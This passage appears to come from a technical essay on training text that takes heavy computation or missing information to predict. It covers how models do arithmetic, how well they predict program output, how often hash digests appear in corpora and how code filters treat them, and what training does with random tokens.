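Suppose a model adds 47 and 38, and finds the last digit by adding angles on a circle divided into ten. Each unit is 36 degrees, so the 7 is at 252 degrees and the 8 at 288. The angles add up to 540 degrees, the same position as 180, which is 5. If another part of the model estimates that the sum is between 81 and 89, only 85 fits both. A 2024 study of GPT-2-XL and other models found this kind of split, with attention layers mainly handling remainders and the layers between them approximating the size of the sum.

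Other researchers found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that read a three-digit number as one token. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, whose work Satariyan and colleagues discuss, found a collection of rules that each apply to a certain range of inputs. They found no dedicated mechanism for carrying.

Because models compute the carry only approximately, their ten-digit sums are often off by one when the carry is close to the boundary between two whole numbers, where a little noise can push it across. Bolton and colleagues looked for the same pattern in multiplication by small models and didn't find it. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% of nearly 17,000 products right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When the tens digit was wrong, it still had the right parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time, compared with 44% by chance. This suggests that the model tracks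 a digit's parity more reliably than its exact value, but models of similar size from Meta and Google showed no such effect.

### Long arithmetic in 2026

The best large models can now multiply four-digit numbers without writing any steps. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, gave 13 models ten solved examples and told them to answer immediately. Qwen3.5-397B got 99.3% right, GPT-5.5 98.5%, Gemini 3 Flash 96.0%, Claude Opus 4.6 65.7% and GPT-5.2 33.2%. These scores don't show whether the models learned to multiply from calculator output on web pages, because their developers may have added generated arithmetic or worked solutions to the training data.

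With a scratchpad, some models can multiply much longer numbers. In *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test updated in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 correctly multiplied numbers of up to nine digits every time. An earlier write-up, *are llms any good at mental math*, shows models splitting the numbers into easier parts and adding the results. But *LLM Mental Math* has only seven problems, each asked five times, and models could have seen the longest, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, online.

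Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, used a much larger set of problems and found that accuracy often approached zero on the hardest ones. They measured difficulty by multiplying the total number of digits by the number of nonzero digits, so 47 × 36 scores 16 and a product of two five-digit numbers without zeros scores 100. Accuracy was often near zero at scores around 100. Their tests included older models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

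A scratchpad also helps only if each written step is small enough for the model to compute in a single pass. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a small model that split 983 × 43 into six products. It got all six right but had to add them in one step, and wrote 43,992 instead of 42,269.

A code tool removes most of the difficulty. Bie, Dick and colleagues (*AI-rithmetic*, 2026) asked models to add numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. That version usually wrote a short Python program, and its errors came from skipping the program or miscopying the result. Python also multiplies whole numbers exactly, so a code tool should help as much with long products.

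When Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did arithmetic without code, most of their errors came from misaligning the digits of the two numbers or from a wrong carry where a column added up to 9 or 10. Adding two random 100-digit numbers involves about 19 such columns. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each, it will make at least one mistake in about 17% of sums.

### Partial credit

These errors show how arithmetic differs from a hash, because a wrong answer can be partly right. A model that treats the eight digits of 30,675,535 as random has a loss of 26.6 bits. Estimating the product to within 1% leaves about 610,000 possible numbers and lowers the loss to 19.2 bits. Multiplying the last digits of the factors gives the last digit of the product, which rules out nine tenths of those numbers. This lowers the loss to 15.9 bits, a total reduction of 40% without any carrying.

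Partly working out a SHA-256 digest doesn't lower a model's loss the way partly working out a product does. The middle digits of a product are the most like a hash, and training stalls on them. But even there, a model that knows the column's sum, and the carry to within one, can narrow the digit to three choices, which lowers its loss on that digit from 3.3 bits to 1.6.

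## Program outputs and execution logs

Tutorials, notebooks and bug reports often show a program's code followed by what it printed. A program with a loop can run for any number of steps before it prints a line, while multiplying two four-digit numbers takes a few dozen operations. If the code and its input are on the page, the output often adds no entropy, but predicting it can still take far more computation than a model can do in a single pass.

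### Short programs with long runs

This Python program has ten lines:

```
best = most = 0
for start in range(1, 1000000):
    n, steps = start, 0
    while n != 1:
        n = n // 2 if n % 2 == 0 else 3 * n + 1
        steps += 1
    if steps > most:
        best = start
        most = steps
print(best, most)
```

It takes each number below a million, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. Starting from 6, this takes eight steps: 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The program then prints the starting number that took the most steps, followed by the number of steps:

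`837799 524`

The program runs its inner loop about 130 million times to produce these nine digits. Storing the counts for smaller numbers could cut the work more than tenfold, but would still leave millions of steps. A large model does billions of multiplications in a single pass, but in perhaps a hundred layers, each of which depends on the results of the one before. Following the rule from 837,799 down to 1 takes 524 sequential steps.

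A model might still get this output right from memory, because it is the answer to a popular programming puzzle. Raising the limit to two million changes the output to `1723519 556`, which a model is less likely to have memorised.

A formula can replace a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to 100, but no method gives a shortcut for every program. Suppose a predictor could take any program that prints 0 or 1 within a day and work out its output in under an hour. We could then write a program that gives its own code to the predictor and prints the opposite of the prediction. This program would finish in about an hour, which is within the one-day limit, and the predictor would be wrong about it. The argument is a version of the time hierarchy theorem, and unlike the theorems about one-way functions, it needs no unproved assumption.

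Alan Turing used similar reasoning in 1936 to prove that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it ever stops. But this doesn't make typical cases hard. In *CWM* (2025), Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team tested its Code World Model, a language model with 32 billion parameters, on 230 small programs, half of which run forever on some input. The task was to determine whether each program always stops and, if not, give an input that makes it run forever. Always answering that the program stops would have scored 50%. The model got 37% right when it answered immediately and 94% when it reasoned first.

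### Predicting output without running the code

Zaremba and Sutskever (2014), in *Learning to Execute*, trained small recurrent networks to read programs one character at a time and produce their output. One of their programs was:

```
j=8584
for x in range(8):
    j+=920
b=(1500+j)
print((b+7567))
```

The correct answer is 25011. The network read each program only once and had limited memory, so the researchers allowed only programs that can be evaluated in a single pass. They banned nested loops and kept the number of repetitions small. A correct answer doesn't show that the network ran the loop, because adding 920 eight times gives the same result as adding 7,360 once.

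Zaremba and Sutskever measured accuracy by giving the network the correct earlier digits before it predicted each new one, which is also how language models are scored in pretraining. They noted that accuracy would almost surely have been lower if the network had relied on its own earlier predictions.

A common modern test is CRUXEval, which Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) introduced in *CRUXEval*. It has 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with an input and an output. A language model wrote the functions, and the researchers then removed those that needed complex arithmetic or many steps, according to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024). GPT-4 predicted 81% of the outputs when it reasoned step by step. Two years later, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 99%, as Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) report in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*

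GPT-5.2's score probably overstates its ability. When Spiess and colleagues changed the inputs, its accuracy fell to 80%, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%. They also tried telling the models to keep track of data types and consider errors. With that prompt, GPT-5.2 scored only 76% on both the original and the changed inputs. One explanation is that it had memorised some of the published answers and recalled them only when the question appeared in its published form. The researchers traced only part of the drop to cases where it wrongly predicted an error.

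The prompt mattered even more for inputs that crash the program. GPT-5.2 named the right error in 15% of these cases with the standard prompt, which doesn't mention errors, and in 81% when the prompt mentioned them. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 49% to 98%.

Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) used longer programs in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*. Of their 400 cases, 318 came from the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Each case had one input that led to a shorter run and one that led to a longer run. The researchers also asked the models for the values of certain variables partway through a loop and just after it ended. The models could not run code. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

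| Model | Reasoning | Output, shorter run | Output, longer run | Variables during loop | Variables after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Minimal | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | High | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | High | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
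| Qwen3.8-27B | Off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The scratchpad made the largest difference. Without it, two of the three models almost never gave the right variables. Thirty of the cases used a single routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. On these, the best model answered 6 of 120 questions correctly, and the others got none right.

### Accuracy and the number of steps

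Accuracy usually falls as runs get longer. Spiess and colleagues counted the decisions that each program made while running, such as loop checks and "if" tests. Across 14 models, average accuracy was 59% for runs with at most one decision and 34% for runs with more than 27. Gemini 3 Pro showed no such decline. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) found that when models were given written arithmetic procedures, the share of responses that contained a readable answer fell by about 25% as the procedures grew from 5 steps to 95.

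The number of steps may not be the cause, though. Chen and colleagues report 2,397 comparisons between a shorter and a longer run of the same Python code. Switching to the longer run turned 528 right answers wrong and 147 wrong answers right. But the longer runs could also involve larger numbers, longer outputs and different branches of the code. Within each type of question, doubling the number of steps raised the odds of an error by only about 5%, which is within the statistical uncertainty.

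A model can sometimes predict the output of a long run without following every step. In one of the cases, a loop reads a string of 0s and 1s, updating two counters and a running total at each character. The longer input is "01" repeated 501 times, so the loop runs 1,002 times and the program prints 251502. After $k$ repetitions of "01", the running total is always $k(k+1)$, so a model can get the same answer by multiplying 501 by 502. The length of the run is therefore only an upper limit on the work that prediction requires, and scores alone can't show whether a model followed the steps or used a formula.

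### Models trained on execution traces

Ordinary training text rarely shows the steps between a program's first line and its output. To supply them, Meta's team ran more than 120 million Python functions and recorded the local variables before and after each line. For example, if a function sets `y = x + 1` and returns `y`, the trace for an input of 3 lists, in order, `x` as 3, the line `y = x + 1`, `y` as 4, and the return value 4. The team also traced contest programs and software tests.

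To measure the effect of these traces, the team trained versions of a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of data. Adding traces raised its accuracy at predicting CRUXEval outputs from 44.6% to 73.9%. With or without traces, the model fixed about 18% of the real software bugs in a standard test.

The full-sized model was still more accurate when it wrote out the steps. On CRUXEval outputs, it scored 58 to 67%, depending on the format, when it had to answer immediately. It scored 88% when it wrote a full trace and 94% when it reasoned in ordinary language. Reasoning in ordinary language took more than twice as many tokens as a trace.

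*Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) examines where Meta's model fails. Some traces were too long for the space available. Most other errors involved strings, which made up 46% of CRUXEval's outputs but 73% of the wrong answers. Rahmani blames the way the model splits text into tokens. For example, "-." is a single token on its own, but the tokens for "a-.-.b" don't include it, so the model has trouble finding "-." there.

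Rahmani also tested programs that repeatedly swap the values of five variables. The model's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 swaps, even though it wrote down all five values each time. It usually failed by miscopying the next line of the program, which made every later value wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, the model was still 90% accurate after 128 swaps.

When a pretraining log lists every step, the model sees the correct earlier steps before each prediction. It can therefore have a low loss on every line and still make mistakes when it has to write the whole log itself.

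*Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (Beck, Gehring and colleagues, 2026) trained Meta's model further to skip steps, using traces with commands such as "go to the end of this function". Its accuracy at predicting a CRUXEval function's return value in one jump rose from 58.1% to 77.9%, and to 83.2% when the prompt also gave the line containing the return statement. Accuracy still fell as the jumps covered more of the run.

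Another approach rewards a model for predicting intermediate values correctly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepCodeReasoner*, inserted print statements into programs and trained a model to predict what each would print. The model scored 82.9% on a test of program execution details, compared with 77.3% for GPT-4o. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) instead turned execution traces into about 80 million plain-language descriptions, then rewarded the model for correct outputs.

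### Finding an input from an output

CRUXEval also has a reverse task, in which the model is given a function and its output and has to find an input that produces that output. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two tasks on a mixture of existing test problems and code from popular software projects. The table compares percentage accuracy on the two tasks.

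| Programs | Model | Output from input | Input from output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval | Code Llama 34B | 46 | 50 |
| CRUXEval | GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 81 | 75 |
| CRUXEval | Meta's 8B model, without traces | 44.6 | 45.8 |
| CRUXEval | Meta's 8B model, with traces | 73.9 | 51.5 |
| CRUXEval | Neural debugger, 32B | 83.2 | 66.5 |
| Liu's simpler problems | Average of ten models | 72.3 | 65.6 |
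| Liu's more complex problems | Average of ten models | 36.1 | 28.2 |

The two models that were weakest at predicting outputs did slightly better at predicting inputs. Training on traces helped much more with outputs than with inputs, probably because a trace contains the steps for running a function but not for undoing it. Beck and colleagues also trained their model on traces in reverse order. The reversed traces show how one run reached its result, but they don't include a search for an input that would produce it.

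The gap between predicting outputs and predicting inputs is modest partly because any input that works counts as correct. For one program that printed 80, the recorded input was "80 970", but four models answered "54 3", which also makes it print 80. If a web page gave the output before the input, pretraining would score the model only on the input on the page, so the model would also lack the information to tell which working input that was.

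Most of the functions are also fairly easy to reverse. For example, if a function adds an "a" to the end of a word, the model only has to remove that letter. A program that prints the SHA-256 digest of its input can be just as short, but scores on these tests don't measure whether a model could reverse it.

Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues (2026) used a different reverse task in *The Path Not Taken*. The model has to change an input so that the program runs code it had skipped. They found that a model that did well at this task or the forward task couldn't necessarily do both for the same program.

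### Clocks, files and machine state

These tests give the model everything that determines the answer. Chen and colleagues excluded two programs because their output varied between runs, and Meta's traces leave out global variables and effects outside the program. Real logs depend on much more. Suppose a program prints:

```
09:26:53.209 INFO reading sales.csv
09:26:53.589 INFO read 1204 rows in 0.38 s
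09:26:53.590 INFO skipped 17 rows, kept 1187
```

The words come from the program's code, and a model can learn them from earlier lines even if it never sees the code. The times come from the computer's clock. If the gap between the first two lines could be anything up to a second, the three digits after the decimal point in the second line carry about 10 bits of entropy, which no amount of computation can remove. The numbers 1204 and 17 come from a file. A model could find the 1204 by counting if the file is on the page, but otherwise this information is missing too. The other two numbers need only subtraction, since 0.38 is the difference between the first two times and 1187 is 1204 minus 17.

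Other parts of a log depend on the machine in less obvious ways. If a Python program prints an object that has no text form of its own, the output may contain the object's address in memory. Liu and colleagues therefore had to write out the contents of such objects before asking models to predict them. A test report such as "142 passed, 3 failed" depends on code in other files and on the versions of other software installed on the machine.

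The same problem arises for models that learn to imitate a computer terminal, the window where people type commands and read the results. *ECHO* (2026) notes that a terminal's output shows only part of the machine's state, omitting most of its files and running processes. To supply some of this missing information, *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) includes a snapshot of the machine's initial state in the model's prompt. If that snapshot lists a folder's files, the prompt contains the information needed to compute the output of a command that counts them.

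A machine-learning program can run for hours and print only a few lines, such as its final accuracy. *MLE-World* (2026) trains a model to predict these lines from the program's code and a description of the conditions it will run in. If the description omits the training data, some of the uncertainty about the accuracy comes from that missing information. Even with all the data and a fixed random seed, predicting the accuracy exactly could require repeating the whole training run.

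## How much of the training text is of this kind

Hash digests are easy to find on the web and in code, but nearly all of them belong to files or messages that the reader never sees. Yudkowsky's argument depends on text where the digest appears before its plaintext, and such text is probably much rarer.

### Digests with and without their plaintexts

Programs use digests mainly as labels and checks. Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, identifies each saved change (a commit) by a digest. Lock files, which record the exact version of every package a program uses, often list a digest for each one. The table shows where digests and similar strings occur.

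| String | Input that produced it | Is the input on the page? |
|---|---|---|
| Random-looking name of a web image | Often the image file | No |
| Digest in a lock file | A software package | No |
| Commit identifier | The project's files, the previous commit, the author, date and message | Only partly |
| Cryptocurrency address | A public key | Rarely |
| Base64 image in a web page | The image file | The string contains the whole file |
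| RSA private key | Two primes | Yes, after their product |
| Version number of a Java class | The class's name, fields and methods | Yes, mostly after the number |
| Digest in a test of a hash function | A short string | Yes, before or after the digest |
| List of cracked passwords | A password | Yes, usually after its digest |

When the input doesn't appear in the text, the predictor lacks information, and more computation rarely helps. Base64-encoded images are similar in practice. They are easy to decode, but image formats compress their data, so the decoded bytes still look almost random.

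A Git commit identifier is an intermediate case. Git's log prints the identifier first, then the author, date and message, which are all inputs to the hash. But the hash also covers a digest of the project's files, which the log omits. Without that digest, a predictor can't test its guesses at the message against the identifier, just as it can't test guessed passwords against a hash made with a long hidden salt.

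The usual file format for an RSA private key closely resembles Yudkowsky's list of products and factors. It lists the product, then the public and private exponents, then the two primes. The private exponent is the hard part to predict, because an efficient algorithm can find the primes from the product and both exponents.

Another natural example is the long version number near the top of many Java classes, the units that make up a Java program. Programming tools often compute this number by hashing the class's name, fields and methods, most of which come later in the file. But programmers often edit a class without updating the number, which then no longer matches the code below it.

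Tests of hash functions can also print the digest first. A common Java testing library expects the correct answer before the code under test, as in this line:

`assertEquals("5d41402abc4b2a76b9719d911017c592", md5("hello"));`

Plaintexts in such tests tend to be well known, so a model can memorise them along with their digests. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024) looked for the most frequent digests in the Stack Exchange part of the training corpus for BLOOM, an open language model. It notes that some digests, such as the MD5 digest of an empty string, recur in error messages and code.

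### Counts in open corpora

Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) searched two open corpora for random-looking strings, namely MD5 digests, three kinds of SHA digest, addresses on the Ethereum blockchain and Java version numbers (*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*). They found 30,637 in the Pile, an 825-gigabyte corpus of web pages, code, papers and books, and 23,571 in Dolma, which is larger. About three quarters of those in the Pile came from GitHub, where programmers share code, and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

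According to *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), the Pile has 383 billion tokens and version 1.7 of Dolma has 2.6 trillion. That makes about one string per 12.5 million tokens in the Pile and one per 110 million in Dolma. The Dolma count has no entry for general source code, which probably explains part of the difference.

Both counts are too low. Rossi and colleagues wanted strings for testing whether a model had trained on a particular dataset, so they removed duplicates and discarded strings that a classifier could distinguish from random ones. They also found 293 strings in the Pile's validation and test sets, which make up about 0.2% of the corpus. At that rate, the whole Pile would contain about 150,000, five times their total.

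They didn't record whether the plaintext was nearby. Both digests they print from Dolma are unpaired. One is the name of an image on a page of ideas for children's parties, and the other is a commit identifier in a biology paper. Their count also leaves out FineWeb, a widely used collection of filtered web pages.

Other audits have looked for different things. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports sixteen analyses of ten corpora, including checks for duplicates, machine-written text and personal information. Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, scanned Common Crawl, the web archive behind many corpora, for passwords and keys that still worked. The scan found nearly 12,000 in 2.67 billion pages, or about one per 220,000 pages, according to CPO Magazine's *Nearly 12,000 Live API Keys for AWS, MailChimp, and WalkScore Found*. A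 randomly generated key has no plaintext, so these finds count as missing information, not as hard-to-invert text.

### Filters for encoded strings

Developers remove some of this text before training, especially from code. As *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* explains, the team behind The Stack v2, a large open collection of code, searched each file for three patterns:

- at least 64 characters in a row that could be base64
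- at least eight hexadecimal bytes in a row
- at least eight Unicode codes in a row

They removed a file if any match was longer than 1,024 characters or if the matches made up more than half of the file.

A single digest in an ordinary program therefore passes the filter. A SHA-256 digest is just long enough to match the base64 pattern but is far below the 1,024-character limit. MD5 digests, with 32 characters, and SHA-1 digests, with 40, are too short to match the pattern on their own.

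Another rule removes most files in which fewer than 25% of the characters are letters. *StarCoder* (2023) introduced this rule to catch files full of numbers. It doesn't catch a list of digests, because six of the sixteen hexadecimal digits are letters, so random hexadecimal text averages 37.5% letters.

Rules about file types probably remove more digests. The team dropped text, JSON and YAML files longer than 512 lines, which removes many lock files. They kept plain-text files only if they had names such as "readme" or "requirements", so a password list saved as `passwords.txt` would be excluded. In pull requests (proposed changes to a project), they kept only a tenth of the JSON and YAML files with "lock" in their path. A separate program redacted keys and passwords.

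*OpenCoder* (2024) describes a stricter set of about 130 rules, with thresholds that vary slightly between programming languages. One rule removes files in which more than 40% of the characters are hexadecimal. Another removes files in which long unbroken strings make up more than 40% of the text inside quotation marks, because such strings are often base64, hashes or web addresses. The team also excluded whole file types, including checksums, lists of Git revisions and public keys, but allowed Go Checksums, which list digests of the packages a Go program uses.

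A rule meant to remove repetitive tests may also remove many paired digests. It drops files in which more than 40% of the lines contain an "assert" statement, and a file that tests a hash function can consist mostly of such lines.

The OpenCoder team also used a language model to find files that were unusually hard or easy to predict, then adjusted the rules accordingly. They reasoned that text with a very high loss may contain no pattern a model can learn. Hard-to-invert text is therefore a likely target for filtering, even if no rule mentions it.

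Neither project reports how much its rules for encoded strings removed, only the combined effect of all its filtering. For 32 popular languages, The Stack v2 shrank from 6,457 gigabytes after deduplication to 1,923 in the training set, partly because the team deliberately cut back HTML, Java and JavaScript. In OpenCoder's corpus, filtering reduced Python from 493 to 271 gigabytes, JavaScript from 1,925 to 227, and XML from 1,934 to 13.

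Newer corpora use many of the same rules. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) applies OpenCoder's filters, and *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses a relaxed version that counts how many rules each file breaks. *Common Corpus* (2025) follows The Stack v2 and also removes files that are at least 75% digits.

### A rough estimate of digests before plaintexts

Nobody appears to have published a count of digests that come before their plaintexts. The following estimate for the Pile is mostly guesswork, but it shows which assumptions matter:

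1. The Pile contains 500,000 digests. Its validation and test sets suggest 150,000, and the screening and removal of duplicates hid an unknown number of others.
2. One in 20 has its plaintext nearby, which leaves 25,000.
3. One in three of these comes before the plaintext, which leaves about 8,000.
4. One in ten of these has a plaintext that is neither famous nor easy to guess, which leaves about 800.

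That is one pair per 480 million tokens. Only the first assumption is based on any data. If all four are wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the number of pairs could be as low as 10 or as high as 70,000. At 60 tokens per pair, even 70,000 pairs would be about one token in 90,000.

A single list of a million cracked passwords could overturn the estimate, because it would contain more pairs than the highest figure. OpenCoder's rules would remove such a list from a code corpus, because more than three quarters of its characters are hexadecimal if each line has an MD5 digest, a colon and an eight-letter password. A list on an ordinary web page might remain, because web corpora use different filters. But people have cracked those passwords, often by guessing, so many of them would not meet the fourth assumption.

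Java version numbers could outnumber the other pairs. Rossi and colleagues counted about 1,200 in the Pile, again after screening. Each is 64 bits long, so it can lower the loss on the rest of its class by at most 64 bits, and only if the class still matches the number.

### Arithmetic, program output and summaries

Text that takes some computation to predict, but is much easier to invert than a hash, is far more common. The training set for the largest StarCoder 2 model has 913 billion distinct tokens, and several parts of it are of this kind.

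| Part of the training set | Tokens (billions) | Share | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 30.3 | 3.3% | Abstract before the paper |
| Pull requests | 19.5 | 2.1% | Description before the change |
| Notebooks with outputs | 14.7 | 1.6% | Code before its output |
| Source code paired with compiled code | 6.0 | 0.7% | Each comes first in half of the pairs |
| Small sets of maths and coding problems | 5.8 | 0.6% | Mostly question before answer |

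These figures are upper limits, because most tokens in a paper or notebook are ordinary prose or code. The maths problems include more than 110 million short program-generated questions, many in arithmetic or algebra. Nobody seems to have counted the calculated totals on ordinary web pages, or the pages that give a conclusion before the evidence.

The team compiled about 4 million programs into LLVM IR, a form between source code and machine code. They deliberately put the compiled version first in half of the pairs of source and compiled code, so the model has to predict the source. Compilation is much easier to reverse than a hash, but it discards comments and many names, so part of the prediction loss comes from missing information.

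The team also rearranged about a quarter of the ordinary code files, moving a piece from the middle to the end so that the model could learn to fill gaps. The model therefore predicts that piece after seeing the code that originally followed it. If the piece contains a plaintext and the code after it contains the digest, the move puts the digest before the plaintext, which makes the pair harder to predict.

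### Synthetic text and code in 2026

By 2026, language models had written a large part of some training corpora. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of them synthetic. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a mix of natural text, rewritten web pages, and problems and solutions generated from scratch. For code, *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) lists generated summaries, tests, commit messages and translations between programming languages.

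Synthetic text probably makes hard-to-invert text rarer. When a language model writes from left to right without hidden notes, it computes the probability of each token as it goes. A predictor of the same kind and size could in principle match those probabilities, so predicting the text doesn't have to take more computation than writing it. If the model includes a digest without running the hash function, the digest is usually made up and has no plaintext.

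The gap can return if the generator had information that the trained model lacks. *It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, a synthetic corpus of almost 80 billion tokens based mostly on Wikipedia. One model writes a question about a passage, and another writes the reasoning and answer using the same passage. A model trained on the question without the passage has to recall the facts or work them out, whereas the generator could copy them. For arithmetic, the developers changed the numbers in about 3,000 problem templates and recalculated the answers, which is the easy direction to compute.

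If the 12 trillion natural tokens in K2-Horizon's corpus contained digests before plaintexts at the rate estimated for the Pile, the whole corpus would contain about 26,000 hard pairs. Stricter code filtering would lower that number. Outsiders can't make even this rough calculation with much confidence for the leading companies' models because, as *It's All Training* points out, the companies' synthetic datasets are not public.

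Training on code has increased the amount of program output and text about code changes in training data. After its main training stage, K2-Horizon trains on another 1.9 trillion tokens, which include records of AI agents using tools. These typically show a command followed by the program's response. Step 3.5 Flash's corpus includes full commit histories and 90 billion tokens of code-editing examples, in which the model has to find the files causing a problem or predict the change that fixes it.

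## What training does with tokens a model cannot predict

Suppose a corpus contains a SHA-256 digest with no plaintext nearby, and each of its 64 hexadecimal characters is one token. An untrained model with a 50,000-token vocabulary gives every token about the same probability, so its loss on the digest is about 1,000 bits. After training on enough other digests, the model gives each of the 16 hexadecimal characters a probability of about 1/16. The loss is then 4 bits per character, or 256 bits in total, and falls no further unless the same digest appears again.

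### Guessing, then memorising

In *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024) trained several models on random strings, repeating each string 100 times. Most strings had 1,024 letters, drawn from alphabets of 2 to 26. The models first learned which letters could occur, and their accuracy stalled at the level expected from guessing among those letters. Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, reached this plateau after about eight repetitions. Its accuracy then rose again as it memorised individual letters, in no particular order.

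Llama-2 13B skipped the first stage because it could infer the alphabet from about 100 letters of the string. It did go through a guessing stage when the researchers used non-Latin characters.

Strings with larger alphabets were harder to guess but quicker to memorise. Pythia-1B memorised the 26-letter strings but never fully memorised the two-letter ones. The researchers don't explain why, but it is possibly because training pushes harder on tokens to which the model assigns a lower probability. The push is 15/16 of its maximum for a character with a probability of 1/16, and half its maximum for one with a probability of 1/2.

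*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures the two stages in bits. It reports training adapters, small sets of extra parameters added to a finished model, on random sequences with 704 bits of entropy each. Training on the largest dataset lowered Qwen2.5-0.5B's loss on unseen random sequences from 1,068 bits to about 840. The loss did not fall below 704 bits on any training sequence, so the adapter had learned what random sequences look like without storing any of them.

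In a real corpus, billions of other tokens come between two copies of a digest, and Speicher's team found that models forget old strings as they train on new ones. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* compared the loss of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on digests from its corpus and on random hexadecimal strings. The test could reliably identify digests that occurred at least 90 times, but a detectable drop in loss is much less than full recall.

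### Capacity in bits per parameter

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can store by training small transformers on ever larger sets of random strings. The amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling parameter precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites about 2 bits per parameter, based on synthetic facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 for another family of transformers. At these rates, one SHA-256 digest takes up between 70 and 330 parameters.

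A large model therefore has room for many digests. If the Pile has 500,000 of them, as assumed earlier, storing them all would use at most 2% of the capacity of a model with 8 billion parameters. Most digests would fit but occur too rarely for the model to memorise them.

Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text stored details of individual samples until their capacity filled up. As the dataset grew beyond that point, the models relied more on patterns that apply to many texts. The only such pattern in a random string is its alphabet.

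### Sorting tokens by their loss

Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, followed individual tokens while they trained a model with a billion parameters on 15 billion more tokens of mathematical web text. They sorted about 320,000 test tokens by how the loss changed:

| Loss during training | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Low throughout | 51% |
| Fell | 26% |
| Rose | 12% |
| High throughout | 11% |

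They attribute the last group to uncertainty in the text. But a high loss, like a loss curve, doesn't show whether the model lacks information or computation.

The method, selective language modelling, first trains a reference model on high-quality text. It then scores each token by the loss of the model being trained minus that of the reference model, and trains only on the highest-scoring 60 or 70%. This raised the average score on nine sets of test questions, mostly in mathematics, from 21.6% to 38.1% for the small model and from 55.8% to 66.2% for one with 7 billion parameters. Some of the gain may come from steering training towards text like the reference data rather than from dropping noise.

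A digest scores about zero under this method because both models have a loss of 4 bits per character on it. The plaintext that produced a digest also scores about zero if neither model can invert the hash. Selecting tokens this way therefore favours what the reference model has already learned and weakens any pressure to learn what the reference model can't do.

Later methods differ on which tokens to drop. *Forgetting* (2025) applied a similar score to fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. Keeping 70 to 80% of tokens worked best, while keeping only those with a positive score made results worse. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) drops the predictable tokens instead. It is meant for training that repeats a small corpus many times, where the loss on hard tokens starts to rise while the loss on easy tokens stays low.

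### Whether noise harms the rest of the model

Random text in the training data does little damage. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on web text mixed with random tokens. The loss on clean text rose by 0.2% when 5% of the training data was noise, and by about 1% when 20% was. The difference was smaller between models trained on the same amount of clean text, so part of the harm came from noise taking the place of clean text. The loss on the noise itself barely fell.

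The model trained with 20% uniform noise averaged about 71% on four text-classification tests, as did the model trained without noise. Noise concentrated on a narrow range of tokens was easier to predict and raised the loss less, but it lowered the average score to about 70% in one of the two test set-ups.

If we assume the Pile contains 500,000 digests of 40 tokens each, they make up about 0.005% of it. That is a thousandth of the lower noise level, so the digests' effect on everything else a model learns is probably too small to measure.

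Noise inside a sentence can also mislead the model about the words that follow. In *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced about 10% of the tokens in ordinary text, either with random tokens or with plausible wrong words. In some runs the model had to predict the false tokens but never received them as input, and in others it received them as input but had to predict only the true tokens.

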